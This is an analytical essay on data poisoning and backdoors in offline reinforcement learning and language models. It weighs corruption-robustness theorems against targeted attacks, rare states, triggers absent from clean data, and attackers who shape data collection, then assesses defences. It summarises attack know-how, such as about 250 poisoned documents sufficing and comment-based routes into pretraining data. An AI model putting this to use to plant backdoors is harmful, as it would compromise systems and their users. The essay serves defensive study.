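The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' model knows the true environment, reads the clean log and then replaces any εN records. Their upper bounds hold with high probability however the adversary chooses the replacements. The bounds therefore cover targeted attacks on at most εN records, and the learner doesn't need to know whether the adversary wants a lower return, a particular policy or a backdoor.

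The guarantee limits which policies an attacker can install. Suppose it keeps the learned policy's return within 5% of the best possible. An attacker who tries to install a policy that earns 20% less than the best will almost certainly fail, however cleverly they choose which records to corrupt, but they might still install one that earns within 5% of the best.

With uniform coverage, the proof gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem states. Zhang and colleagues define suboptimality as an average over starting states, but their proof bounds the error of the estimated backup at every state, action and step. If that error is at most e everywhere, the estimated values are within H·e of both the best achievable values and the learned policy's true values. The policy therefore loses at most 2H·e from any starting state, including one the attacker targets.

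That argument holds only if there is enough clean data on every state an attacker might target, and clean data on rare states is scarce.

### Losing everything in 1% of episodes

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in the road on 1% of its trips, and handling this badly loses the trip's entire return. A policy that always handles it badly loses 1% of the average return, which satisfies a guarantee that the loss is at most 5%.

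A targeted attack can succeed by changing very little data. For example, a log might contain 100,000 trips, each treated as a single decision, with 1,000 involving a pedestrian. Those 1,000 trips are split equally among five actions, so each action has 200 records. Braking succeeds 95% of the time and accelerating never does. If an attacker changes the 200 accelerating records from failure to success, altering 0.2% of the log, an ordinary learner will prefer to accelerate when a pedestrian is present. Its average return over all trips will fall by about 1%.

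A learner given ε = 0.2% must allow for all 200 records of any one action being false. Its lower bound for each of the five actions is therefore zero, and it has no basis for choosing among them. If it happens to choose accelerating, it still satisfies the 5% guarantee.

The state-by-state bound does not help here either. The rarest state-action pairs make up at most 0.2% of the log, so ξ is at most 0.002. Ignoring constants, in a ten-step version of the problem, R-LSVI's corruption term H³ε/ξ is below the maximum return only if ε is below 0.002%, or two records in 100,000.

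Raising the penalty for accidents is not an easy fix, because these bounds scale with the range of possible returns. If a normal trip has a return of 1 and an accident has a return of -100, the range is 101, and accidents on 1% of trips still lower the average return by 1% of that range.

A better approach is to apply the theorem to the critical situation alone. R-LSVI computes its penalties from the log, not the distribution of starting states, so the theorem also covers the same policy when every episode starts with a pedestrian in the road. If this situation occurs at the start of a fraction p of episodes, restricting the theorem to it raises κ by a factor of at most 1/p. The bound grows with √κ, so it rises by a factor of at most 1/√p, which is 10 for p = 1%.

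An average bound of 0.5% of the return then becomes a bound of 5% in the critical situation. Dividing the average loss by the situation's frequency would have given a weaker bound of 50%. But the average bound grows with √ε, so reducing it from 5% to 0.5% requires ε to be a hundred times smaller.

### Signals that the clean environment never shows

A backdoor's trigger may never occur in the clean environment. Every policy then has zero probability of reaching the states that contain it, so the agent's actions in those states don't add to its suboptimality. An agent with a working backdoor could therefore still satisfy a guarantee of zero suboptimality.

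In Gong and colleagues' BAFFLE experiments, poisoning lowered performance without the trigger by only 3.4% on average, which would fit within a 5% allowance. When the trigger was present, performance fell by about half or more.

Theory suggests that ordinary performance can be an even weaker sign of poisoning. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a small model of a poisoned classifier. They find that poisoning a fraction π of one class reduces accuracy on clean inputs by an amount of order π², which is on the order of 0.01% when π = 1%.

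A defender of the corruption theorems can fairly argue that the trigger is a separate attack. Sticking a patch on the road sign changes the environment after training, which a theorem about training-time corruption does not cover. The designer could also include the trigger in the model of the environment and seek a guarantee for that model.

The reply is correct about the theorem, but it leaves the user exposed. A guarantee for triggered states needs clean records that contain the signal, and the designer does not know what the signal is. The attacker also may not have to supply the signal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models that control a computer. Their more effective trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's own machine.

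Linear theory has one advantage against backdoors because its feature map φ is fixed before anyone sees the log. If the trigger does not change φ(s,a), it cannot change the policy's action. A network that learns its features from the poisoned log can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik calculate that an attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model adapts its features. In experiments with small networks on image data, feature learning also lowered the strength required. An audit based on a linear model could therefore underestimate what an attacker can do to a neural network.

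### Does the attacker control a fraction or a number?

ε-contamination gives the adversary more records as the log grows. This suits a fault that affects a constant share of readings, or an intruder who can rewrite the whole database. A person who uploads fabricated episodes to a shared dataset can more plausibly produce a certain number of them, however large the dataset becomes.

The best evidence on this question comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of its kind to date. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text.

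The poison consisted of 100, 250 or 500 documents, scattered at random through the training text. Each one contained a short piece of genuine text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

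Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on examples of desired behaviour. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed.

These results come from models trained to predict text, not from offline reinforcement learning. The training involved no rewards, value estimates or pessimism, and the backdoor was about as simple as possible. The results are still relevant because they contradict the assumption that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset.

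The result does not contradict the theorems. Suppose an attacker can falsify 250 records, whatever the size of the log. The last two columns show what share of the relevant records would then be false, first for an action that makes up 1% of the log and then for a signal that occurs only in the attacker's records:

| Size of log | ε | False share, action with 1% of the log | False share, signal absent from clean data |
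|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 100% |

More data dilute the attack wherever clean data exist. A backdoor avoids dilution because honest records never mention its signal.

This is the strongest defence of the fraction-based theory. If the attacker can corrupt a fixed number of records, m, the learner can set ε to m/N, and the unavoidable average loss dHε falls as the log grows. In a table of single decisions with rewards from 0 to 1, the appropriate penalty for a pair with n records is m/n. For m = 250, a pair with 25,000 records has 0.01 subtracted from its estimated value, while a pair with 250 records, all forged, has 1 subtracted, which leaves it with no value. A learner that applies this penalty would reject the forged pair in a log of any size.

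The defence requires the learner to identify which records support each decision. This is straightforward with a table and possible with fixed features. A neural network pools the records of similar states, so an image with a small patch in the corner may appear well supported because of thousands of images without the patch.

### What later work found about the fixed number

In its account of the study, Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page longer. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model.

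Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get text into pretraining data by posting comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 72% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean the text. Multiplying these rates gives each attempt about a 0.13% chance of inclusion, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software.

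An attacker who targets an offline dataset may not have this difficulty. Gong and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies or maintains the dataset, and Zhou and colleagues assume a malicious provider or processor. Such an attacker could include any number of false records, although fear of discovery might limit the number somewhat. Gong and colleagues found that higher poisoning rates also damaged ordinary performance, which a developer might notice.

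It is less clear that a few hundred documents are enough for a more complicated backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to take a harmful action when given a signal. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. When they reduced the poison to 0.0005%, the backdoor became much weaker but did not disappear. That was still about 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, and the result comes from a single training run.

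Seddik and Seddik's model does not predict a constant number of poisoned samples either. If clean data grow twentyfold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger has to become about twice as strong, so the poisoned fraction still has a weak effect in their model. For offline reinforcement learning, the cautious reading is that a small ε is no evidence of safety, and the number of false episodes an attacker would need is unknown.

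### Attackers who shape the log

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the adversary alters clean records after they have been drawn from a fixed distribution, and every record it changes counts toward the corrupted fraction. Someone who influences how the data is collected can do damage that doesn't count toward that fraction.

Suppose the best treatment for a disease would normally appear in 10,000 of the 100,000 records in a hospital's log, but an attacker persuades doctors to avoid it, so it appears in only 100. No record is false, so ε is zero. But κ for a policy that uses the treatment grows by a factor of up to 100, and R-LSVI's bound grows by a factor of up to 10. The attacker can then rewrite all the evidence about the treatment by altering 100 records instead of 10,000.

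The bound for ordinary pessimism still holds after the first step of this attack, because it is valid even if an adversary chooses the actions, as long as the recorded outcomes are genuine. But the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

Choosing records after seeing their outcomes is worse. If half of a clinic's 1,000 patients recover and it submits all 500 recoveries but only 100 of the failures, the effect is the same as changing 200 failures to recoveries in an honest sample of 600. A third of the clinic's submitted records therefore count as corrupt when measuring ε, although each one would pass an audit against the original files.

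A dishonest contributor may also control everything it sends. The ε-contamination model allows this, since it doesn't matter whether the false records come from one source or many. But a contributor that supplies 5% of the log can corrupt all of that 5%, which is about 1,000 times the limit of roughly 0.005% that the uniform-coverage guarantee places on ε for ten steps and 200 state-action pairs.

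A contributor that supplies a small share of the dataset can still be the only source of data about a particular action. If only one hospital in a hundred performs a certain operation, all of the learner's data about that operation comes from that hospital.

The remaining assumptions are that the feature map is correct and, if the data lack full coverage, that an upper limit on ε is known. If the features omit something that matters, such as whether the road is wet, uncorrupted records will not fit the linear model, and the bound no longer applies, even to clean data.

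### Theorems and tested networks

The theorems cover every attack within the budget, but only for a narrow class of decision problems. Neural methods such as UWMSG and RIQL run on realistic problems. Each adapts ideas from a theory without meeting all of its assumptions, and the evidence for their robustness comes from a few attacks that were not tailored to them.

Good performance on corrupted data therefore does not mean that a theorem's guarantee applies to a neural network. A developer who trains RIQL on a log with at most 1% corruption is using a method that has performed well under particular kinds of noise, but the ε-contamination guarantee covers a different algorithm, R-LSVI.

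### Remedies and what they cost

Per-state certificates address targeted manipulation most directly, because they apply to any state the agent meets, including one that contains an unknown trigger. In the voting scheme of Wu and colleagues, ten added trajectories can control the votes of at most ten of the 50 sub-policies when the trigger appears. If the other 40 still choose the right action, that action wins the vote.

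Certifying an action against 250 added trajectories requires a margin of 500 votes, and so at least 500 sub-policies. Split among 500 sub-policies, the Freeway log of 121,892 trajectories would give each about 244. A log ten times as large would give each about 2,440, roughly what each had in the original experiment with 50 sub-policies. Collecting more data therefore strengthens the certificate against an attacker with a fixed number of trajectories. But in bottleneck states, the number of added trajectories an action is certified against can still be close to zero.

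Limiting the number of records accepted from each source keeps one contributor from supplying too much of the data. The limit has to apply to each important decision as well as to the whole log, because a contributor with 1% of all records may have every record of a rare action. Taking the median across sources also limits the effect of false reports. Suppose five hospitals report average success rates of 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 1.00 and 1.00 for a treatment, and the last two reports are false. The mean is 0.76, but the median is 0.61, and two false reports out of five cannot push the median outside the range of the honest ones.

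The method loses data from specialists, whose unusual results may be genuine, and does not help with a treatment that only one hospital offers. It also needs a reliable record of where each piece of data came from. Filtering suspicious records is a weaker substitute. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must submit 2,500. If it catches 99%, the attacker must submit 25,000. Hu and colleagues warn that filters have little to detect when the poison is written as ordinary prose.

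More coverage of critical states reduces the attacker's advantage there. In the pedestrian example, each action had 200 records and the attacker could falsify all of them. With 4,000 records of each action, the same 200 alterations would move an average by at most 0.05, too little to make accelerating look better than braking. To get that coverage, the developer would have to collect 19,000 extra records, including thousands in which a car accelerates towards a pedestrian. Only a simulator could supply the acceleration records, and it may not reproduce people's reactions accurately. The developer also has to know in advance which states are critical.

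Trusted data are useful for training, but the evidence is mixed on whether further training on them removes backdoors. Gong and colleagues found that further training on clean data barely weakened their backdoor. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that made a language model comply with harmful requests. Hu and colleagues trained on similar preference data, which left their backdoor almost unchanged. Graf and colleagues studied poisoned data that shifted a model's preference between two companies without a trigger. Clean instruction training removed more than 85% of the effect in their larger models but only about 60% in the smallest.

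One possible explanation is that clean training works against a backdoor when it covers the same behaviour as the poison. The preference data in the first language-model study rewarded refusing harmful requests, which the backdoor had disabled. This can't be the full explanation, because Hu and colleagues also trained their models on clean computer tasks and most of the backdoor remained.

Trusted tests are more dependable for rare situations. If a policy always fails in a situation that occurs in 1% of episodes, 500 random test episodes have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such failure. The testers have to look at individual failures, because the average return would hardly change. For a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the chance falls to 5%, and for an unknown trigger it is zero.

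| Remedy | Protects | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-state certificates | The action in any state, with or without a trigger | Hundreds of policies, each trained on little data | Small certified numbers where the vote is close |
| Limits on each source | Decisions with several independent suppliers | Reliable provenance and some lost data | Fake accounts and sole suppliers |
| More coverage of critical states | Situations that the developer can list | Data from rare or dangerous events | Unknown triggers |
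| Clean training data | Sometimes removes existing poison | Verified data about the right behaviour | Unpredictable results |
| Trusted tests | Detects failures in known situations | Access to the environment or a good simulator | Very rare situations and unknown triggers |

Hu and colleagues also favour checking actions before the agent carries them out, a defence that does not depend on the data. A hospital, for example, can refuse any dose above a safe maximum, whatever the policy recommends. This works when someone can tell that an action is harmful without knowing the context. Accelerating a car is usually harmless, though, and a rule that blocks it only when a pedestrian is in the road needs a pedestrian detector that the same attacker has not poisoned.
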